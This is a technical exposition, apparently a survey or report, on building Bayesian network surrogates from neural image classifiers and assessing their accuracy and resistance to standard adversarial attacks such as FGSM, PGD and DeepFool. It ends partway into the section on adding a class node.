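# Approximating Neural Network Classifiers with Bayesian Networks: Extraction, Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness

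## Background: neural classifiers, Bayesian networks and adversarial inputs

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label for it. It computes the label in thousands or millions of small arithmetic steps, and even the people who trained it can seldom explain what any one step contributes. A Bayesian network is a much smaller model, a graph of a few variables, each with a table of probabilities that a person can read line by line. A Bayesian network built from a trained classifier can roughly reproduce the classifier's behaviour. Such a Bayesian network is called a surrogate, and the classifier it stands in for is called the original network.

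People who build Bayesian network surrogates for neural classifiers report that a surrogate with about a dozen variables can recover most of the original network's accuracy. More surprisingly, they report that the surrogate loses less accuracy than the original when someone deliberately tampers with the inputs. Whether these reports hold up depends on details of how both models work.

### Neural classifiers

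The classifiers at issue are chains of layers. A layer is a list of numbers, one for each unit or "neuron", and each number depends on the numbers in the layer before. Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021), in *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks*, write the computation in two steps. Neuron $j$ of layer $i$ first forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant, the bias:

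$$\hat n_{i,j} = W_{i,j}\,(n_{i-1,1}, n_{i-1,2}, \dots) + b_{i,j}$$

The neuron then passes the sum through an activation function, and the result is its activation. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero: $n_{i,j} = \max\{0, \hat n_{i,j}\}$. Some layers work differently, such as max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small window of the previous layer. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a large set of labelled examples.

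The last layer has one number per possible label, and a function called softmax turns those scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability. The layers between the input and the final layer are called hidden layers.

Berthier and colleagues use as one example a network that classifies images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. Its first layer slides eight small filters across the image and produces 5,408 numbers. The next computing layer reduces these to 42, and the last produces ten, one for each digit. The network is tiny by current standards, but it has 227,688 weights and biases. It labels about 98% of validation images correctly, but nobody could tell from its weights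 why it mistook a particular 4 for a 9.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network over discrete variables has two components (Darwiche, 2010, *Bayesian networks*). The first is a directed acyclic graph, in which each node is a random variable and no path along the arrows returns to its starting node. A node's parents are the nodes with an arrow into it. The second component is a conditional probability table for each node, which gives the probabilities of the node's values for each combination of its parents' values. A node without parents has an unconditional table.

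Together, the graph and the tables fix exactly one probability distribution over all the variables at once, and its formula is a product with one factor per node:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

A small medical example from Darwiche shows how this works, with one of its two diagnostic tests left out. The graph is a chain of three nodes: sex → condition → test. The population is 55% male and 45% female. The condition affects 5% of the men and 1% of the women. The test comes out positive for 80% of people who have the condition and for 20% of people who don't. The probability of picking a man who has the condition and tests positive is therefore $0.55 \times 0.05 \times 0.80 = 0.022$. The same multiplication fills in the other seven cases:

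| Sex | Condition | Test positive | Test negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| male | yes | 0.0220 | 0.0055 |
| male | no | 0.1045 | 0.4180 |
| female | yes | 0.0036 | 0.0009 |
| female | no | 0.0891 | 0.3564 |

Suppose a test comes back positive and nothing else is known about the patient. How likely is the condition? The positive column adds up to 0.2192, and the two entries in it with the condition present add up to 0.0256. So

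$$P(\text{condition} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.0256}{0.2192} \approx 0.117$$

The answer is under 12%, because healthy people are so numerous that their false positives far outnumber the true ones. Every query is answered by adding up the probabilities of the cases that fit both the question and the evidence, then dividing by the total probability of the evidence. In classification, the unknown variable is a label, so we compute the probability of each label given the observations and pick the most probable one. The full table doubles in size with every two-valued variable, so software rarely writes it out. Darwiche describes algorithms that avoid doing so, though their speed can depend heavily on the shape of the graph and on the query.

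The chain has no arrow from sex to test, and this omission carries a precise meaning. In a Bayesian network, every variable is independent of its non-descendants once the values of its parents are known. (The descendants of a node are whatever one can reach from it by following arrows.) This is conditional independence. Murphy (2006), in *Directed graphical models*, gives the general formula: $X_i$ and $X_j$ are conditionally independent given $X_k$ when

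$$p(X_i, X_j \mid X_k) = p(X_i \mid X_k)\,p(X_j \mid X_k)$$

In the example, the probability that a person with the condition tests positive is $0.0220 / 0.0275 = 0.80$ for men and $0.0036 / 0.0045 = 0.80$ for women, so sex gives no further information about the test result once the condition is known.

Sex and the test result are dependent when the condition is unknown, even though no arrow joins them. A man then tests positive with probability 0.23 and a woman with probability 0.206, so sex carries some information about the test, all of it through the condition. The independence statements are assumptions made by whoever drew the graph. Real data may contradict them, and answers computed from the tables will then be somewhat wrong, however carefully the tables were filled in.

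The assumptions reduce the number of free numbers from seven, for the full distribution over three two-valued variables, to five for the chain. The reduction grows quickly with the number of variables. Berthier and colleagues derived a Bayesian network from the digit classifier above, with six two-valued variables in three ranks of two and arrows from each rank to the next. It needs 18 free numbers, while the full distribution has 63. A node with $p$ parents, each of which can take $m$ values, has a table of $m^p$ rows, which sets a hard limit on how densely one can connect a surrogate.

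Darwiche distinguishes three ways of making a Bayesian network: an expert can write it by hand, a program can translate it from another formal description, such as a system design, or an algorithm can learn it from data. Learning is easiest when the graph is fixed in advance and every example records a value for every variable, because the tables can then be filled in by counting how often each combination of values occurs. The Liverpool surrogates meet both conditions. Mathematically, the arrows only have to encode independence statements. People often read them as causes, which tends to work well for hand-drawn networks, but an arrow in a network fitted to data is not by itself evidence of a cause.

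### Bayesian neural networks are a different thing

The word "Bayesian" in "Bayesian network" causes much confusion. Judea Pearl coined the term partly because reasoning with such a network relies on Bayes' rule to update on evidence. As Darwiche stresses, the name does not imply that the network's probability tables must be learned with Bayesian methods, and simple counting is enough.

A Bayesian neural network, by contrast, is a neural network with a probability distribution placed on its weights, as Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Neural Networks*, defines it. The idea is easiest to see with a single unknown number. Heckerman (1996), in *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks*, uses a thumbtack that lands either on its point, "heads", or on its flat head, "tails". Its true probability of heads, $\theta$, is unknown. The Bayesian analyst starts with a distribution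 over the possible values of $\theta$, the prior, and uses Bayes' rule to turn it into an updated distribution, the posterior, after watching some throws. With a prior from the convenient beta family, with parameters $\alpha_h$ and $\alpha_t$, the predicted probability of heads after $h$ heads in $N$ throws is

$$\frac{\alpha_h + h}{\alpha_h + \alpha_t + N}$$

If both parameters are 2 and seven of ten throws come up heads, the prediction is $9/14$, or about 0.64. The prior pulls the estimate from the raw frequency of 0.70 towards one half.

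A Bayesian neural network gives the same treatment to every weight. In place of one value per weight, training yields a posterior distribution $p(w \mid D)$ over all the weights $w$ given the training data $D$, and a prediction averages over it:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

Such a model is still a neural network with all its layers, and is no easier to interpret than an ordinary one. By contrast, a Bayesian network extracted from a classifier has only a few nodes, each with a fixed table of conditional probabilities.

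Even specialists confuse Bayesian networks with Bayesian neural networks, which place probability distributions over a neural network's weights. *A Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks Using Bayesian Network Abstraction* (Alshareef, 2023), a doctoral thesis from Liverpool, surveys uses of Bayesian networks within neural networks but includes papers about distributions over weights. The confusion matters when judging Bayesian network surrogates. Wicker (2021) mentions, with reservations, evidence that Bayesian learning of weights can make a classifier harder to fool, but this evidence does not directly apply to a surrogate made of probability tables.

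### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one altered slightly and deliberately so that a classifier mislabels it. In an example that Alshareef reproduces, adding a little carefully chosen noise to an image of a traffic light makes a classifier label it "lipstick", though the image looks the same to a person. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2025) still describes training robust deep learning models as an open problem.

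To say what "slightly" means, one writes the altered input as $x' = x + \delta$ and limits the size of the perturbation $\delta$ to some number $\varepsilon$. Size can mean several things. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the $L_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

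The meaning of a value of $\varepsilon$ depends on the norm and the pixel scale. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which here run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an $L_\infty$ size of 0.1 and an $L_2$ size of $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$. Turning one black pixel white gives a size of 1 in both norms. In one set of experiments, Alshareef allows $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for attacks limited in $L_\infty$ and $\varepsilon = 10$ for an attack limited in $L_2$. On that pixel scale, the $L_2$ limit is much looser, because it permits a change of about 0.36 to every pixel, which would be easily visible.

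Three attacks recur in the experiments on these surrogates. Each uses the attacked model's gradient with respect to the input, which is the direction in which small pixel changes most quickly alter the model's output or error.

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), due to Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step. Let $J(x, y)$ be the loss, the measure of error that training tries to make small, for input $x$ with correct label $y$. The attack computes the gradient of the loss and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises it:

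$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Alshareef describes the step as going against the gradient, but that would lower the loss and help the classifier, so anyone implementing the attack should take the sign from the formula. One small step can have a large effect because the changes across pixels add up. If a score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels and the weights average 0.05 in absolute size, shifting each pixel by 0.1, with the signs chosen so that every shift pushes the score the same way, moves the score by $784 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 \approx 3.9$. A gap of 3.9 between two softmax scores corresponds to odds of about fifty to one.

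Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), from Madry and colleagues, repeats the step. A neural network's loss surface is curved, so the best direction at the starting point may not be the best one a little further on. PGD takes a short step of length $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient, and steps again. Whenever the perturbation outgrows the budget, the attack projects it back to the nearest point of the allowed region. In the $L_\infty$ version one round is

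$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

where the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ simply clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. In the $L_2$ version it shrinks the whole perturbation to length $\varepsilon$. Given enough steps and the same budget, PGD is normally a more severe test than FGSM. (The "descent" in the name is a convention, since the attack climbs the loss.)

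DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, turns the problem round. It has no budget to spend and looks for the smallest change that flips the label. For a linear classifier with two classes, where the sign of $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ decides the label, geometry gives the answer at once. The shortest way to the boundary is

$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

With $w = (3, 4)$ and $f(x) = 5$, this is $(-0.6, -0.8)$, a move of length 1. A real network is not linear, so DeepFool treats it as linear near the current point, steps to the predicted boundary, and repeats until the label changes. The perturbations tend to be small and to stop just past the attacked model's boundary. A second model with a slightly different boundary may well still label such an input correctly, even if it is not robust more generally.

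### Why build a surrogate

Berthier and colleagues use Bayesian networks to address a problem of scale. Many methods for analysing a neural network need more computation with each added neuron or parameter, and most handle one input at a time, which makes them impractical for large networks and datasets. A Bayesian network with a few nodes can summarise how the neural network behaves across the whole dataset. They also hold that meaning should be sought in patterns across a hidden layer rather than in single neurons.

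One can use the surrogate to try to explain the original network, either by fixing the value of an internal variable and observing how the labels shift, or by fixing a label and finding which internal values usually occur with it. One can also monitor the network in service, raising an alarm when an input produces a combination of values that never occurred in training, and test it more systematically by looking for internal values that no test input has yet produced. These uses all require the surrogate to follow the original network closely, because explanations drawn from a poor surrogate do not apply to the original.

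Using the surrogate as a classifier in its own right, for its resistance to attack, is a separate aim that conflicts with copying the original network faithfully. If an input fools the network, a surrogate that labels it correctly does not match the network on that input.

Much of the work on this kind of surrogate comes from the University of Liverpool. A 2021 paper by Berthier and colleagues, one of whom worked at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, introduced the extraction method and released it in the software tool DeepConcolic. That version did not predict labels. *Quantifying the Importance of Latent Features in Neural Networks*, a 2022 workshop paper by Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues, used the Bayesian network to estimate which internal features matter most. *Robust Bayesian Abstraction of Neural Networks* (Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues, 2023) added prediction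 and the claim of robustness. It was presented in July 2023 at the International Conference on Machine Learning and Cybernetics (ICMLC) in Adelaide. Another workshop paper in 2023 applied the feature weights to software testing. The fifth chapter of Alshareef's November 2023 thesis derives from the conference paper and contains the prediction method and the accuracy results.

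## Turning hidden layers into a Bayesian network

All the Liverpool surrogates are based on the extraction method of Berthier and colleagues, which starts from a trained classifier and a set of inputs, normally the classifier's training data. The user picks a few layers, reduces the activations of each to a few numbers, divides the range of each number into intervals, and counts how often the intervals occur together. The original network's weights don't change. Most of the difficulty is in choices the method doesn't specify, and the published experiments resolve only a few of them.

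### Choosing layers and recording activations

The original network must be a chain in which each layer takes its input only from the previous layer. Almost any layer in the chain can be used. In *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021) list convolutional, max-pooling and ReLU layers, dense layers (where every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer), and even layers that only rearrange numbers. DeepConcolic can select layers automatically, but they advise specifying them by hand.

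There is no rule for which layers to pick. For one set of experiments, Alshareef took three layers from networks with more than fifteen. Two came directly after blocks of convolutions, and the third was a dense ReLU layer a few layers before the output. Alshareef believed that activations at these points capture the patterns relevant to the decision. That is plausible, but someone working with a different architecture should expect to try several combinations.

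The builder then runs the training inputs through the network and records each chosen layer's output in a matrix, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The tutorial's example network is for Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 small training images of clothing. Its first layer produces 21,632 numbers per image, or about 1.3 billion for the whole training set, which take up over 5 gigabytes at four bytes each. Because the matrices can be this large, DeepConcolic lets the user work from a sample of the training data.

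In their formal definition, Berthier and colleagues use each neuron's weighted sum before the activation function. The tutorial refers instead to the chosen layers' output values, and in Alshareef's experiments the dense layer's output has already passed through ReLU. The two versions give different features because ReLU turns every negative sum into zero, erasing the differences between those sums. Either version can work, but the builder has to use the same one when extracting the features and when applying them to new inputs.

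### Projecting each layer onto a few features

A layer can have thousands of neurons, but a Bayesian network is practical with only a few nodes per layer, so the next step replaces each layer with a few hidden features. The default technique is principal component analysis (PCA). PCA treats each training input as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. It finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on.

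In symbols, let $h_1, \dots, h_M$ be the layer's activations for $M$ training inputs and $\mu$ their mean. The covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(h_i-\mu)(h_i-\mu)^{\top}$$

The directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$ are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, in order of decreasing eigenvalue, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. The $j$-th hidden feature of an input with activations $h$ is its coordinate along $u_j$:

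$$\lambda_j(h) = u_j \cdot (h - \mu)$$

In a layer with two neurons, a mean of $(2, 1)$ and a first direction of $(0.8, 0.6)$, an input with activations $(4, 2)$ differs from the mean by $(2, 1)$, so its feature value is $0.8 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 1 = 2.2$. A real feature is calculated the same way, using all the neurons in the layer.

In a worked example, Alshareef first rescales every neuron's output to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Berthier and colleagues implemented PCA both with and without such scaling. Without scaling, neurons with large outputs dominate the features, but scaling gives a neuron that hardly ever varies as much weight as one that varies a lot.

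Independent component analysis (ICA) instead looks for features that are statistically independent of each other, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. It first rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation, then searches for directions along which the values look as unlike a bell curve as possible. This works because a mixture of independent quantities tends to look more like a bell curve than the quantities themselves do. ICA is attractive here because the Bayesian network will treat features of the first chosen layer as independent. However, ICA components have no natural order, whereas PCA ranks its components by variance. Alshareef describes keeping the "top" few components, so a builder using ICA has to decide what "top" means.

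Kernel PCA can capture curved patterns that no weighted sum of neurons can. It computes the similarity between every pair of training inputs, so 20,000 inputs require a matrix of 400 million entries. Berthier and colleagues kept to linear methods because their software's test generator has to express each feature as a linear constraint. Someone who only wants a surrogate can ignore that restriction.

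The choice of feature extraction method seems to matter little for the purposes the Liverpool group examined. In 360 runs of their test generator on a small digit classifier, Berthier and colleagues saw no difference between PCA and ICA in the number of tests generated or the coverage reached. Alshareef measured how strongly the Bayesian network's probabilities shifted under six adversarial attacks and found no noticeable difference among PCA, ICA and kernel PCA. Neither experiment measured how well a surrogate predicts labels. Still, PCA is quick and ranks its components, and these experiments provide no evidence that the alternatives do better.

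A larger worry is that none of the three techniques uses the labels. PCA keeps whatever varies most, but the difference between a 4 and a 9 may lie along a direction with little variance. A principal component is only a direction of large variance and need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, although Berthier and colleagues hypothesise that each component captures something the network has learned. Keeping more components reduces the risk of losing something important, but the tables soon become very large.

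### Cutting features into intervals

A hidden feature can take any real value, but a probability table needs a finite list of values. Discretisation divides the feature's range into intervals and treats each interval as one value. With a single cut at 5, the feature has two possible values, "below 5" and "5 or more", so the Bayesian network treats 5.1 and 50 as the same.

Suppose a feature takes the values −1, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 9 on eight training inputs, and we want two intervals. Equal-width discretisation cuts the range from −1 to 9 at its midpoint, 4, which puts seven inputs in the lower interval and one in the upper. Equal-count discretisation cuts between the fourth and fifth values, say at 1.25, so each interval gets four inputs.

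Equal-width intervals separate unusual values from ordinary ones, but some intervals can be almost empty, which makes the probabilities estimated from them unreliable. Equal-count intervals make better use of the data by spreading it evenly, but they often cut through the densest part of the distribution, where a tiny change in the feature can move an input into the next interval. They also make the tables of the first chosen layer uninformative, because two equal-count intervals each have probability 0.5 whatever the data.

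Density-based discretisation fits the intervals to natural clusters in the data. It places a small bell curve on each training value and adds the curves to get a smooth estimate of how common each value is. It then cuts wherever this density crosses a chosen threshold and at pronounced dips above the threshold. On the eight values above, it would probably make one cut a little beyond 3 and another a little before 9, with an empty interval between them. However, the builder has to choose the threshold and can't fix the size of the tables in advance, because the number of intervals depends on the data.

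Equal-width and equal-count intervals also need a way to handle values outside the training range. Berthier and colleagues add two outer intervals, one for values below the smallest training value and one for values above the largest. These represent behaviour that the training data never produced. Density-based cuts create something similar automatically, since the density drops below the threshold at both ends. In DeepConcolic the outer intervals are optional. Without them, the obvious solution is to count extreme values in the nearest interval, which keeps the tables smaller but hides the fact that the values were extreme.

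Discretisation appears to matter more than the choice between PCA and ICA. Most of the adversarial inputs that Berthier and colleagues found with their test generator came from runs with outer intervals. In Alshareef's experiments with attacks, the cutting method and the number of intervals affected whether the Bayesian network detected a change in the inputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network detected the change by one of the measures when it used five equal-width intervals. These detection results may not extend to label prediction, but a builder with limited time should spend it on the intervals.

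### Joining the features into a graph

Each hidden feature becomes a node, and its intervals become the node's possible values. An arrow runs from each feature in one chosen layer to every feature in the next chosen layer, making the first a parent of the second. There are no other arrows. Three layers with three features each give nine nodes and eighteen arrows. Since all arrows point towards the output, the graph cannot contain a cycle.

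The graph is based on an assumption rather than learned from data. In the tutorial, Berthier, Sun and colleagues call it a causality assumption, meaning that the outputs of a layer depend on the outputs of the layer before. This is true of the original network's full layers but not necessarily of the features, because each feature is only a partial summary and may vary together with activations it omits.

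### Filling the tables by counting

The last step runs a set of inputs through the original network, converts every chosen layer into intervals, and counts. For a feature $f$ with possible value $k$, and a combination $c$ of its parents' values,

$$P(f = k \mid \text{parents} = c) = \frac{\text{number of inputs with } f = k \text{ and parents} = c}{\text{number of inputs with parents} = c}$$

A feature of the first chosen layer has no parents, so its table holds the share of inputs in each interval. In a small example from Alshareef and colleagues, a feature is below 2 for 70% of inputs and at least 2 for the other 30%. The formulas for this step in Alshareef's thesis are ordinary relative frequencies, although Berthier and colleagues describe the step as Bayesian inference.

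The builder can keep the structure and refill the tables from a different dataset than the one that determined the features and intervals, such as a test set. For the experiments with attacks, Alshareef filled the tables from 20,000 training inputs.

The thesis includes part of a real table, for a node named "dense.0". The name means the first feature (numbering starts at zero) of a layer called "dense". Its parents are three features of the layer called "activation", and all four features have three intervals, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Three of the table's 27 rows are as follows, rounded, with the first entry of the lower two rows filled in from the fact that each row adds up to 1:

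| Intervals of the three parents | dense.0 in interval 0 | in interval 1 | in interval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.305 | 0.020 | 0.675 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 0.209 | 0.777 | 0.014 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.328 | 0.344 | 0.328 |

In the top row, all three parent features lie in interval 0, and dense.0 then lies in interval 0 about 30% of the time, interval 1 about 2%, and interval 2 about 67%. These parent values are informative because they practically rule out interval 1. In the bottom row, the parent values give almost no information about dense.0, because the three outcomes are nearly equally likely. The number of rows like the top one is a good indication of how much information one layer's features give about the next layer's.

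Counting fails when no input shows a particular combination of parents, because the formula then asks for zero divided by zero. It also gives poor answers when the combination is merely rare. If a single input has that combination and its dense.0 falls in interval 2, the row becomes 0, 0, 1, which amounts to declaring the other two intervals impossible. The online textbook ArtInt makes the general point that failing to observe a value is not a reason to give it probability zero. The usual remedy is a prior like the one in the thumbtack example, which here means adding a pseudocount to every cell before dividing:

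$$P(f = k \mid c) = \frac{N_{k,c} + \alpha}{N_c + m\alpha}$$

Here $N_{k,c}$ and $N_c$ are the two counts from the previous formula, $m$ is the number of intervals of $f$, and $\alpha$ is the pseudocount. The software guide *Parameter learning* describes two common ways to set $\alpha$. The K2 prior adds 1 to every count, which turns the row 0, 0, 1 into 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and an empty row into probabilities of one third each. The BDeu prior fixes a total number of imaginary inputs for the table and spreads them evenly over its cells. With ten imaginary inputs and the 81 cells of the dense.0 table, each cell gets about 0.12, a much smaller correction than K2's.

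Anyone reproducing the Liverpool results should check how their software treats empty rows. The tutorial's installation instructions specify version 0.14 of pomegranate, a Python library for probabilistic models, and other versions or libraries may treat empty rows differently.

### Where the probabilities come from

The original network is deterministic, so every neuron produces the same number each time the network receives the same image. Why, then, does a table derived from it contain values such as 0.305 and 0.675 instead of only zeros and ones?

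A toy network shows the reason. Let one layer have two neurons, $a$ and $b$, each of which outputs 0 or 1, and let a neuron in the next layer compute $c = a + b$. Suppose the builder keeps only $a$ as the hidden feature of the earlier layer. When $a = 1$, the value of $c$ is 2 if $b = 1$ and 1 if $b = 0$, but $b$ is no longer part of the model. If 70% of the training inputs with $a = 1$ also have $b = 1$, the table will contain

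$$P(c = 2 \mid a = 1) = 0.7$$

The number 0.7 depends on both the information about $b$ that the projection discarded and the make-up of the training data. With a different dataset it might be 0.4, even with the same network weights. Discretisation adds to the effect, because inputs in the same interval can have quite different feature values and map to different points in the next layer.

A table entry is therefore the frequency, in a particular dataset, with which inputs that look alike after the reduction differ one layer later. It does not measure the network's confidence and is unrelated to the softmax probabilities. In principle, keeping all the neurons and dividing their activations into very small intervals could drive every entry to 0 or 1. Almost every row would then describe a single training input, and the Bayesian network would have memorised the dataset instead of summarising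 it.

### How fast the tables grow

A node with $p$ parents of $m$ intervals each has a table of $m^p$ rows, one for each combination of the parents' intervals. Each row has $m$ entries that add up to 1, so $m - 1$ of them are free. For a surrogate with $L$ chosen layers and $p$ features in each, the $p$ nodes of the first layer need $m - 1$ free numbers each, and the remaining $(L-1)p$ nodes need $m^p(m-1)$ each. The total is

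$$p\,(m-1)\,\big(1 + (L-1)\,m^p\big)$$

With three layers, two features and two intervals this gives 18, the figure for the six-node network described earlier. Larger settings look like this, for three layers and 20,000 inputs:

| Features per layer | Intervals | Rows per table | Free numbers in total | Average inputs per row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 18 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 330 | 741 |
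| 3 | 5 | 125 | 3,012 | 160 |
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 54,027 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3,125 | 125,020 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 100,000 | 9,000,045 | 0.2 |

DeepConcolic defaults to two features per layer and two intervals per feature. Alshareef used up to ten intervals with three features per layer, and up to five intervals with five features. With five of each, the average row has about six inputs from which to estimate five probabilities. In practice, many rows have none because the inputs are concentrated in the common combinations.

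The tables grow much faster with the number of features than with the number of intervals. Doubling the intervals from five to ten, with three features per layer, multiplies the rows by eight, while doubling the features from three to six, with five intervals, multiplies them by 125. The number of rows doesn't depend on the size of the original network, so the method can handle large networks, but it can describe them only very coarsely. The outer intervals also add rows. Three features with ten ordinary intervals and two outer ones have $12^3 = 1{,}728$ combinations, and 728 of these include at least one outer interval. If the same training data is used to set the range and fill the tables, those 728 rows will be empty.

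The number of rows for the class node, the extra node that holds the predicted label, is calculated the same way. With nine parents of four intervals each, the node needs $4^9 = 262{,}144$ rows, and Alshareef reports that anything larger was too computationally demanding to run on a CPU.

### Testing the independence assumptions

Each missing arrow in the graph represents an independence assumption, and many arrows are missing. The graph implies that features in the first chosen layer are independent of each other. It also implies that, once the previous layer's features are known, features in a later layer are independent of each other and of features two or more layers back.

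Much of this holds exactly for full layers of activations. In a plain chain of layers, the complete activations of one layer determine everything that comes after it. Once they are known, earlier layers add no information about later ones, and neurons in the next layer add none about each other, because their values are already fixed. This remains true when the Bayesian network leaves out the layers in between. It fails only for networks with skip connections, which pass a layer's output directly to a much later layer. Alshareef explicitly assumes there are none, but many modern image classifiers have them.

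However, the nodes are not full layers, and this causes errors. In the toy network, suppose the next layer has a second neuron, $d = \max(0, a - b)$. When $a = 1$, inputs with $b = 1$ give $c = 2$ and $d = 0$, and inputs with $b = 0$ give $c = 1$ and $d = 1$. So $d$ always falls when $c$ rises. The Bayesian network conditions only on $a$ and treats $c$ and $d$ as independent, so it gives the combination $c = 2$, $d = 1$ a probability of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, even though it never occurs.

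Dependence can also skip a layer. Suppose the builder keeps $a$ and $b$ in the first layer, keeps $c$ but drops $d$ in the next, and a later neuron computes $e = c + d$. If $c = 1$, then either $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, which gives $e = 2$, or $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, which gives $e = 1$. Knowing $a$ would distinguish the two cases, but the graph has no arrow from $a$ to $e$, so the table for $e$ has to average over them.

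The assumption that features in the first chosen layer are independent is the hardest to defend, because even the full activations don't satisfy it. These features all come from the same image, and a picture of a 1 and a picture of an 8 will differ in many of them at once. PCA helps only in part. It makes the features uncorrelated over the data used to compute it, but uncorrelated features can still be strongly dependent. For example, suppose a feature $s$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and another feature is $t = s^2$. Their correlation is zero, even though $s$ determines $t$. A Bayesian network that treated them as independent would give $s = 0$, $t = 1$ a probability of $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac29$, or 22%, though this combination can never happen. Uncorrelated features are independent if their joint distribution is Gaussian, and only here does Alshareef's remark that PCA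 assumes roughly Gaussian data matter. ICA looks for independent features directly but finds them only approximately, and cutting the features into intervals can disturb the result.

One experiment in the thesis looks like a test of the skip assumption but provides no evidence for it. Alshareef moved the values of one feature at a time into a neighbouring interval, refilled the tables and measured how much each had changed. Altering a feature of the first chosen layer changed the second layer's tables by mean squared differences of around 0.008 and did not change the third layer's tables at all. The third layer's tables are counts of second-layer and third-layer intervals, and Alshareef had altered neither, so these tables would have stayed the same for any network and any data. Alshareef instead attributes the lack of change to the structure of the original network.

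A real test is not difficult, because the builder already has an interval for every feature and every input. One measure is the conditional mutual information between a third-layer feature $X$ and a first-layer feature $Z$, given the combination $Y$ of second-layer features:

$$I(X; Z \mid Y) = \sum_{x,y,z} p(x,y,z)\,\log\frac{p(x,z \mid y)}{p(x \mid y)\,p(z \mid y)}$$

The conditional mutual information $I(X;Z\mid Y)$ is zero if $X$ and $Z$ are independent given $Y$, and positive otherwise. Estimates from limited data come out slightly above zero even when the independence holds, so a sensible baseline is the value obtained after shuffling $Z$ among inputs with the same $Y$. The same formula can be used to test whether two features of one layer are independent given the previous layer, or, without the conditioning, whether two features of the first layer are independent. If the violations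 are large, the builder can add arrows, which makes the tables bigger, or accept that the probabilities of combinations of features will be wrong.

### The positive-probability lemma

The Bayesian network gives a probability $B(x)$ to the combination of intervals that input $x$ produces. In a lemma, Berthier and colleagues state that $B(x) > 0$ for every input $x$ in the dataset used to fill its probability tables.

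They omit the proof, which is short. $B(x)$ is the product of one table entry per node. Each entry is a count of inputs divided by a larger or equal count, and both counts include $x$. The numerator is therefore at least 1, so every factor is positive and so is the product.

The guarantee in this proof is weak. If the dataset has $N$ inputs and the network $n$ nodes, each factor is at least $1/N$, so the proof establishes only that $B(x) \geq N^{-n}$. For 20,000 inputs and nine nodes, that lower limit is about $2 \times 10^{-39}$. The lemma would also hold for an untrained classifier or for features chosen at random. It would hold even if every feature had a single interval, in which case every possible input would have probability 1. The lemma does not address labels or how closely the surrogate follows the original network.

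Berthier and colleagues use the lemma to call the Bayesian network an abstraction of the dataset that covers the data and generalises it to further inputs. In ordinary software verification, an abstraction usually has to cover everything the program could do, but this one covers a finite list of examples. When 20,000 inputs fill the tables, the lemma applies only to those inputs, not to the rest of the training set or to new data.

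Berthier and colleagues propose treating any input with probability zero as an outlier. The lemma ensures that this rule never flags an input that was used to fill the tables. The rule can still flag ordinary new inputs, which becomes likely when the tables have many rows estimated from few examples. It can also miss outliers, because an adversarial image that falls in the same combination of intervals as ordinary images gets the same probability as they do, and because the false independence assumptions give positive probability to some combinations that never occur. Adding pseudocounts removes the false zeros, but then every input has a positive probability and the rule never flags anything, so the builder has to choose a threshold instead. A quick way to check whether the rule is useful for a given surrogate is to measure the share of ordinary held-out inputs that get probability zero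 and the share of deliberately unsuitable inputs, such as random noise, that get a positive probability.

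## Adding a class node and predicting labels

The extraction method yields a Bayesian network of hidden features, with no node for the label. Berthier and colleagues included the output layer in their six-node network for digits, but the two nodes for that layer represent projections of the ten output scores, not digits. In the fifth chapter of the thesis, Alshareef adds a class node whose possible values are the labels, so the surrogate can take an image and return a label.

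### Choosing the parents of the class node

The class node has arrows coming in and none going out. Alshareef tries two ways of connecting it. In one, its parents are the features of the deepest chosen layer. In the other, its parents are all the features in the surrogate, which Alshareef expects to improve accuracy at the cost of more computation and memory. The cost is easy to see for a surrogate with three chosen layers:

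| Features per layer | Intervals | Rows with deepest features only | Rows with all features |
|---|---|---|---|
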